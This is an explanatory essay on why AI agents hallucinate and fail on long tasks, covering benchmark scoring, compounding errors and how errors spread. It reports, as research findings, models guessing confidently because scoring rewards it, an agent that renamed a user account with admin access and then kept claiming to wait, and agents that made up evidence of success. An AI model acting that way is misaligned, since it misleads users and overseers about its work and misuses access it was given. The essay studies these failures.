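An agent with low confidence in an entry can also abstain, which means declining to answer or act. The invoice agent would abstain by passing the invoice to a clerk. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason language models hallucinate, which means they confidently state plausible falsehoods.

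Benchmarks usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Developers tune their models to get high scores, so the models learn to guess when they are unsure.

The step about scoring is easy to prove. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

while abstaining earns 0. Since *p* can't be negative, answering is never worse, and it is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a test it would be worth 0.003 points on average, which is still more than "I don't know" would earn.

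Right-or-wrong scoring also rewards guessing on the invoice test. Version A gives 59% confidence to 100 of its 1,000 entries, and 41 of those are wrong. If it passes all 100 to a clerk, its wrong entries fall from 50 to 9, but it also loses credit for the 59 that were right, so its score drops from 95% to 89.1%. Version B never abstains, makes 50 mistakes and scores 95%.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten evaluations from prominent leaderboards. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know", including the science test GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, in which models try to fix problems in real software. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations,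 so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a made-up answer.

The ten benchmarks are a small selection from mid-2025, and abstention makes more sense on some than on others. IFEval, for example, includes tasks such as writing a long summary without commas, where "I don't know" would be an odd reply. Some less prominent tests do give credit for abstaining. On many questions in BBQ, the social bias benchmark, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

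### Confidence thresholds and penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. Under ordinary scoring the same answer is worth +0.6.

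| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Value of answering at 60% confidence | Value of answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

These values assume that the confidence is calibrated. An overconfident model would still answer too often.

With a threshold of 0.75, version A scores 891 − 3 × 9 = 864 points on the invoice test if it passes the 100 doubtful invoices to the clerk, and version B scores 950 − 3 × 50 = 800. With a threshold of 0.5, version A would score higher by entering all 1,000 invoices, because even its doubtful entries are right 59% of the time.

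The company can work out its own threshold from its costs. If a clerk can handle an invoice correctly for $5 and a wrong entry costs $50 to fix, the agent should make the entry only when (1 − *p*) × $50 is less than $5, or when *p* is above 0.9. The designers of a general benchmark can't know these costs. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, but that this harm varies too much between uses for such a penalty to be practical.

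Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question partly because, without it, a model that guesses often will win under a light penalty and one that often abstains will win under a heavy penalty, so test makers would have to agree on which penalty is right. With a stated threshold, one model can be the best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right is high enough. They call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

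A confidence threshold helps a model avoid mistakes only if the model gives lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Version C of the invoice agent gives every entry 95%, so any threshold makes it enter either all of the invoices or none of them.

Kalai and colleagues want penalties for wrong answers added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench. They think a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while most major benchmarks still reward guessing. Some human exams already penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

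A heavy penalty doesn't suit every task, though. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, agrees that ordinary scoring encourages guessing, but notes that some work, such as coding new features, benefits from attempts that might fail. If a programmer can test and discard a bad attempt in seconds, a wrong answer does little harm and the threshold for answering should be low. A wrong fact in a report, or a payment to the wrong account, may go unnoticed for much longer.

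### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis launched a test of its own, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. The current version has 3,000 factual questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives each model three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so an error costs 1 point, as with a threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate is

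wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The leading models have very different hallucination rates. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

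It would be easy to read the 50% as meaning that half of the model's answers are false. But the rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so

share of all questions answered wrongly = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

At a rate of 50%, a model that gets 80% of the questions right is wrong on 10% of all questions, and one that gets 50% right is wrong on 25%. The last two columns of the table show the share of wrong answers for each of the four models at these two accuracies, which are illustrative.

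| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong on all questions, if 80% right | Wrong on all questions, if 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 11.8% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 0.8% | 2% |

A low rate doesn't mean a model knows much. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

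A model with a high hallucination rate can also do well overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. It fails to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate must be about 12 out of 21, or 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right and 10% wrong, and abstains on the other 10%. Its rate is 10/20, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to half of the questions it abstained on, it gets 85% right and still gets 10% wrong, but its rate rises to 10/15, or 67%. Its net score rises too, from 70 to 75, which correctly reflects the improvement. The net score is therefore the better single figure for comparing models, at least for uses where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

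Penalizing errors can change which model ranks first. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led AA-Omniscience in accuracy with 57%. It came third in net score with 20, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 33, according to Artificial Analysis. The difference between GPT-5.5's accuracy and its net score means that it answered about 37% of the questions wrong.

### Calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam

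Humanity's Last Exam uses ordinary accuracy as its main result, with no credit for abstaining, but it also reports a calibration error based on the probability a model gives for each of its answers. A model can therefore guess and still express uncertainty by giving the guess a low probability. When Kalai and colleagues looked in mid-2025, every reported accuracy was below 30%, and most models had a calibration error above 70%. These models were usually wrong and usually gave their answers high probabilities, though the corrections in *HLE-Verified* later showed that faulty questions in the exam accounted for part of the error.

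Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gives every answer with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0 if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right. They add that people may ignore a low-confidence warning, in which case withholding the answer would be better.

A probability is still more useful than a bare "I don't know" when something acts on it. The invoice company can set its own threshold and change it later, which it can't do if the agent has already decided what to withhold. But developers have a reason to improve the probabilities only if they affect the ranking, and a ranking by accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam ignores them.

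Artificial Analysis now uses two tests derived from the exam. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, counts toward the firm's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The firm scores it only on whether the model's answer is right. HLE-MultiChoice, which lets the model decline to answer, is part of a separate ranking.

### Whether scoring shapes how models behave

It is harder to show that developers tune their models to right-or-wrong scores than to show that those scores reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and that OpenAI has published results for the same tests. Developers evidently care about these scores, but that doesn't prove that pursuing them made the models guess more.

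Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning. This fits their argument, but the reinforcement learning relied heavily on human ratings. If raters prefer confident-sounding answers, the model could become overconfident even without any influence from benchmarks.

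Changes in the Intelligence Index offer some evidence about incentives. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that in January 2026 the index added a test of recalling facts without guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro then topped the index with a hallucination rate 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the new model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

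This is consistent with developers responding to scores, but it concerns a single developer, which may have had other reasons to reduce hallucinations. The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 9 points higher on the index than Argon even though the hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%, as the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) noted. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%, so gains elsewhere can easily outweigh a higher hallucination rate.

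Developers also publish hallucination figures, so accuracy isn't the only score they care about. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. These figures aren't comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from a different test of a later model.

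Models would make some false statements however they were scored. Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to the initial training on text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often the model will be asked about ones that never appeared. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this initial training. Kalai and colleagues use scoring to explain why further training doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases.

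In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list scoring as one of four sources of hallucination. The others are flaws in the training data, a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and mathematical limits that they say make hallucination inevitable. For any list of models that a computer could generate, one of their proofs constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. Kalai and colleagues disagree that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that a system that answered from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The disagreement is largely about definitions, because the proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know".

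Another possibility is that models have signs that they don't know an answer but guess anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote anything, the study measured how much more the model favored the first word of an answer than the first word of a phrase like "I don't know". This difference separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

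Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components in each network. Those in earlier layers pushed toward answering, and later ones that pushed toward abstaining were often too weak to reverse this. A small classifier that used the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 points more often than the model did by default. Training that rewards guesses could have produced this imbalance, but the experiment didn't test its cause.

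A direct test would train copies of one model with and without a penalty for errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on Qwen3-14B, an open model. A right answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t* and an abstention earned 0, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with every score multiplied by 1 − *t*. The researchers ran each of four training methods three times and found no consistent gains from one over another. One comparison found no clear advantage for a penalty that varied with the stated threshold over a fixed one. All four methods penalized errors, so the experiment didn't compare penalties with ordinary scoring. It was also small, with only 504 questions in each run.

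Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge whether its answers were right. They compared this selector with a simpler filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9% of questions with the selector and 20.2% with the filter, and the error rate among those answers was 14.5% with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. The selector also did better than the filter on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, without any adjustment. But its average score there was below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

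## From accuracy on one step to success on a long task

Penalties for wrong answers still treat each answer separately, but an agent's job has many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Suppose the company gives its invoice agent a batch of 20 invoices and accepts the batch only if every entry is right. If each entry has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole batch is right is

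0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95²⁰ = 36%.

Compounding is the growing chance of at least one error as the number of steps rises, even when no error causes another. If the agent keeps a running balance, a cascading failure is also possible, because one wrong amount makes every balance from that point on wrong.

The chance of a perfect batch is 36% in both cases, because a batch stops being perfect at its first error. But with independent errors, the average batch has only one wrong entry, while with running balances it has 7.8 wrong balances, because the balance after entry *k* is right only if the first *k* entries are all right, which has a probability of 0.95ᵏ.

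### Task length and success rate

If every step has the same chance *p* of being right, the chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is

success rate = *p*ⁿ.

To find the length at which the success rate falls to *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

The table gives this length, rounded to the nearest step, for several values of *p*.

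| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that is 99.9% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task, but it has a 99% chance of finishing only if the task is no longer than about 10 steps. At any per-step accuracy, the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time is about 1/69 of the length it can complete half the time.

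When *p* is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy on one step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a benchmark score but increases the 50% length from 69 steps to 693.

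Success on long tasks is hard to predict from a test of single steps because it is so sensitive to per-step accuracy. If an agent gets 990 of 1,000 separate steps right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 98.4% to 99.6%. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of success could then be from about 40 to 180 steps.

### Three assumptions

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

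A value of *p* measured on the early steps makes the predicted success rate too high if accuracy falls later in the task, and too low if it rises. Uneven difficulty between steps matters less. With 95% accuracy on every step, the chance of getting through all 20 is 36%. With ten steps at 100% and ten at 90%, which also average 95%, it is 35%.

The prediction is too low when errors cluster in the same tasks. Suppose the agent misreads every invoice from 5% of suppliers and none from the others, and each batch comes from a single supplier. The agent still reads 95% of invoices correctly, and it also completes 95% of batches without an error.

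The prediction is also too low if an agent corrects its own errors. If the agent noticed and repaired 80% of them, its effective accuracy per entry would rise from 95% to 99%, and 82% of its batches would be perfect. Models often can't do this unaided. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey on agents, cites evidence that correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct themselves by training them on reasoning with artificial mistakes. Performance hardly improved, and models that caught an error often repeated it. Outside checks on an agent's work are more promising.

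### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy on a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and reported the new total.

The researchers tested seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

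Larger models completed more steps before failing, although the smaller ones could already do each step. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they did these separately. Keeping a running total of numbers they were given was harder, and combining this with the lookups was harder still. Not all failures were arithmetic mistakes, because roughly a tenth of the samples were counted as errors for breaking the required answer format.

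Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

### Planted errors and self-conditioning

The decline could have come from the conversation's growing length or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

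Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn even when the record contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The conversation was equally long in every version, so the errors themselves must have caused this further drop. Models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that training on text teaches a model to continue in a way that matches what came before, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake likely.

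Increasing model size reduced the errors caused by length but not those caused by self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell when the earlier turns contained some.

Compounding and the growing length of the conversation explain why so few runs were perfect. Self-conditioning can't, because it begins only after a run's first mistake. It adds errors to runs that have already gone wrong, which makes it a form of cascading failure.

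Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the training rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. The models' earlier reasoning was also absent from the record, and they didn't refer back to their old answers when working on a new turn. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step didn't remove the effect.

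Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave leading 2025 models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and could add up about 98 words with 99% success.

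### Follow-up tests in 2026

Later experiments showed effects like self-conditioning in other kinds of work. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) altered the earlier parts of models' long answers and found that errors in those parts made later statements less accurate. Longer answers were also less accurate when the share of earlier errors stayed the same.

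*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on calling software tools. After seeing a call fail, every model became more likely to write exactly the same call again. When the models always wrote their most probable next word, they repeated the failed call on 19% of items, though they had never written it before the failure. Most of the effect came simply from having the call in the transcript, and the error message made little difference.

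The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the Qwen3 models again, this time on a simple counter that they wrote out and increased by one at each step. The counter stayed accurate over lengths at which the running sum had failed.

Reasoning doesn't remove the effect of length. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) turned on reasoning in Qwen3-8B and gave it chains of small calculations in which each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Zhao ran 100 such pairs, eight times at each length. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

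The formula overestimates success here. Given a success rate of 87% on 24 steps, it predicts 0.87 × 0.87, or 76%, on 48. Zhao's figures imply that the model got all 48 steps right in at most 22% of runs.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern with longer chains. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps. In further tests, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell to about the level of a short task. *LEAD* (2026) also found that isolating the steps of a long task made models more reliable, and helped more than just shortening the text they had to keep track of.

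These results matter to the invoice company because its test harness starts the agent with an empty record for each invoice. The agent scored 95% under those conditions, but it may be less accurate on the twentieth invoice of a batch.

The experiments that planted or tracked errors used mostly small or open models, so they are weak evidence about self-conditioning in today's leading models. Length still affects the leading models on at least some tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write code for 3D simulations in which each stage must trigger the next. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (run in the Claude Code harness) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. Simulations with more stages may also be harder in other ways, so these scores can't be used to test the formula.

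### METR's time horizons

Agents have quickly become able to do longer tasks, which is the main evidence against a pessimistic reading of *p*ⁿ. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this progress with time horizons. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has an agent attempt each task, normally six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 50% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that human time is used here as a measure of a task's difficulty, and that an agent typically finishes several times faster than a person.

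*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that METR's horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Compounding errors haven't stopped agents from doing long tasks. This is consistent with the formula, in which halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task an agent can complete at the same success rate.

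*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied *p*ⁿ to METR's data by treating each minute a task takes a human as a step. If the chance of failing in the next minute is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, so an agent succeeds on half the tasks of that length and a quarter of those twice as long. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that it was only a quarter to a sixth, so success fell more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord later concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

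Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape. Suppose an agent is 99.9% accurate per step on half its tasks and 95% on the rest, and its failure rate never changes within a task. Its average success rate is 67% at 20 steps. If all tasks were alike, it would succeed 45% of the time at 40 steps, but it actually succeeds 54% of the time because it still completes most of the easy tasks.

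The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles human times, including failed attempts and rough estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the human time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

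Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR put them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

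*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. One extrapolation, projected from other benchmark scores rather than measured by METR, gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the companies' horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible as set, but a gap this large is still a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to everyday work.

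### From 50% to 99% success

A 50% horizon doesn't determine how long a task an agent can do with 99% success. The answer depends on the shape of the curve. METR's has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The next table starts from a 50% horizon of 27 hours and compares this curve with a constant failure rate. The ratios between horizons come from METR's 2025 study, so the results are illustrations and not measurements of a current model.

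| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's curve, with the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| METR's curve, with the 80% horizon a sixth of the 50% horizon | 4.5 hours | 4 minutes |

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. If so, and if the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon after about six doublings, or 22 months at the current pace.

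The 50% figure is also an average over tasks that differ greatly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It may be very reliable on some long tasks, but six runs of a task can't show that, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of succeeding on all six.

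METR's time horizons don't cover the invoice company's batches. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same rule, a batch of 20 invoices is a short task done 20 times. The company would have to test whole batches, without resetting the agent between invoices. To show with 95% confidence that more than 99% of batches are error-free, it would need 299 error-free batches in a row.

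## How one wrong output spreads through an agent's work

A wrong amount in the invoice agent's running balance makes every later balance wrong, but anyone who adds up the entries again can find where the error began. More often, an agent's errors spread through its notes, plans and messages, where they are harder to trace.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes the terms fault, error and failure from dependable computing and applies them to agents. A fault is a possible cause of an error. An error is a deviation in the system's state, which includes the agent's beliefs, plans and files. A failure is a violation of the specification, which sets out what the system must achieve and what it must not do along the way.

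Suppose version B of the invoice agent reads a 1 in a supplier's account number as a 7. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong number in the supplier's record is the error. A failure occurs when a payment goes to the wrong account. If a clerk corrects the record before the next payment, the error does not cause a failure.

The specification also limits what an agent may do, so an agent can finish its task and still fail. For example, it fails if it enters every invoice correctly but emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger.

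### From a false belief to a lasting change

A false belief does more damage if the agent stores it, because it then outlasts the task that produced it. Ordinary software protects stored data with integrity checks, which confirm that the data hasn't changed since it was saved. The wrong account number passes such a check because it is the number version B saved.

Reuse can make the belief look better supported than it is. When the next invoice arrives with the correct number, version B may treat that number as suspicious because it differs from the record. If a separate agent makes the payments, it takes the number from the record and never sees the invoice, so it is even less likely to notice the error.

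The last step is an action that is hard to undo. After the payment leaves the bank, restoring the agent's files to an earlier state won't bring the money back and may cause a second payment. Ordinary software prevents duplicates by attaching a key to each request so the bank can recognize a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent writes its request again, perhaps in a different form, so it may not match the old key.

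In one study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, the agents kept and reused a false belief or other wrong state in 74 of the runs. The error typically began in one agent's notes or plan, passed to another agent in a message, and then influenced an action.

This kind of spread can be a small share of what an agent does. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six systems that search the web and write reports, using 100 tasks chosen because they provoke made-up claims. In the five systems whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier made-up claim. Those percentages leave out false claims that rested on earlier false claims. When they traced both kinds of spread in Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run.

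### The agent that waited for Alex Turner

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) is a benchmark that simulates a software company, with a language model playing the agent's colleagues. In one task, an agent had to ask a colleague where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server.

Wang and colleagues reconstructed one run from its log. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, and the agent never changed the name back. (*TheAgentCompany* describes what seems to be the same case, but there the agent renames "another user".)

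The agent first went wrong when it renamed an account instead of searching the directory, which left a wrong name in a system that other people use. It then messaged the wrong colleague and believed it had asked Alex. It twice saw evidence that it hadn't, but never reacted. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would let it try again, but wouldn't correct the account name.

It is hard to say how many of the agent's 98 actions were wrong. Waiting was reasonable if Alex had received the question, so a grader who goes by the agent's beliefs will find only a few mistakes, while one who goes by the facts will find more than 80. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that later actions may look wrong only because they depend on an earlier mistake. In the running-sum experiment, Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by marking each turn against the model's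 own previous total.

### When errors begin and when they show

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when such errors usually begin in coding agents on Terminal-Bench. Agents do the benchmark's tasks by typing commands, and the score depends only on the final state of the computer. The study covers seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three harnesses.

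The study started with 3,843 complete runs and kept only those from the 89 tasks that had results for every combination of model and harness. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and human annotators then read the runs and decided the final labels.

The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error, which Wang and colleagues would call a fault, is the wrong step that determined the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign is the first output that shows something went wrong.

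In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. It got no sign of the mistake until step 23, when a command returned the message "not a git repository". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts such silent failures with traditional programs, which report an error where they fail.

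| | Median step in failed runs | Step in the website run |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 | 2 |
| Lock-in | about 12 | 6 |
| First visible sign | about 16 | 23 |

The decisive error usually came early, at a median of step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. Lock-in, the point after which the run could no longer recover, came at a median of step 12. The median gap between error and lock-in was only one step. This gap is not five steps because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. In 39% of failed runs there was no time to recover, but in 239 runs recovery remained possible for more than ten steps.

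Lock-in is judged in hindsight from the agent's failure to recover, which doesn't prove that it couldn't have recovered. A better agent might have moved the finished website into the repository at step 23. The short time for recovery therefore partly reflects how poorly these agents corrected themselves.

In 58% of failed runs, the decisive error was ignoring, forgetting or misreading information the agent had access to. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption, as in the website run. In another 33%, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or ability.

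Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in, the point at which a run could no longer be saved. In 24%, the agent spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. In 26%, the agent at some point made up evidence of success, usually at or after lock-in.

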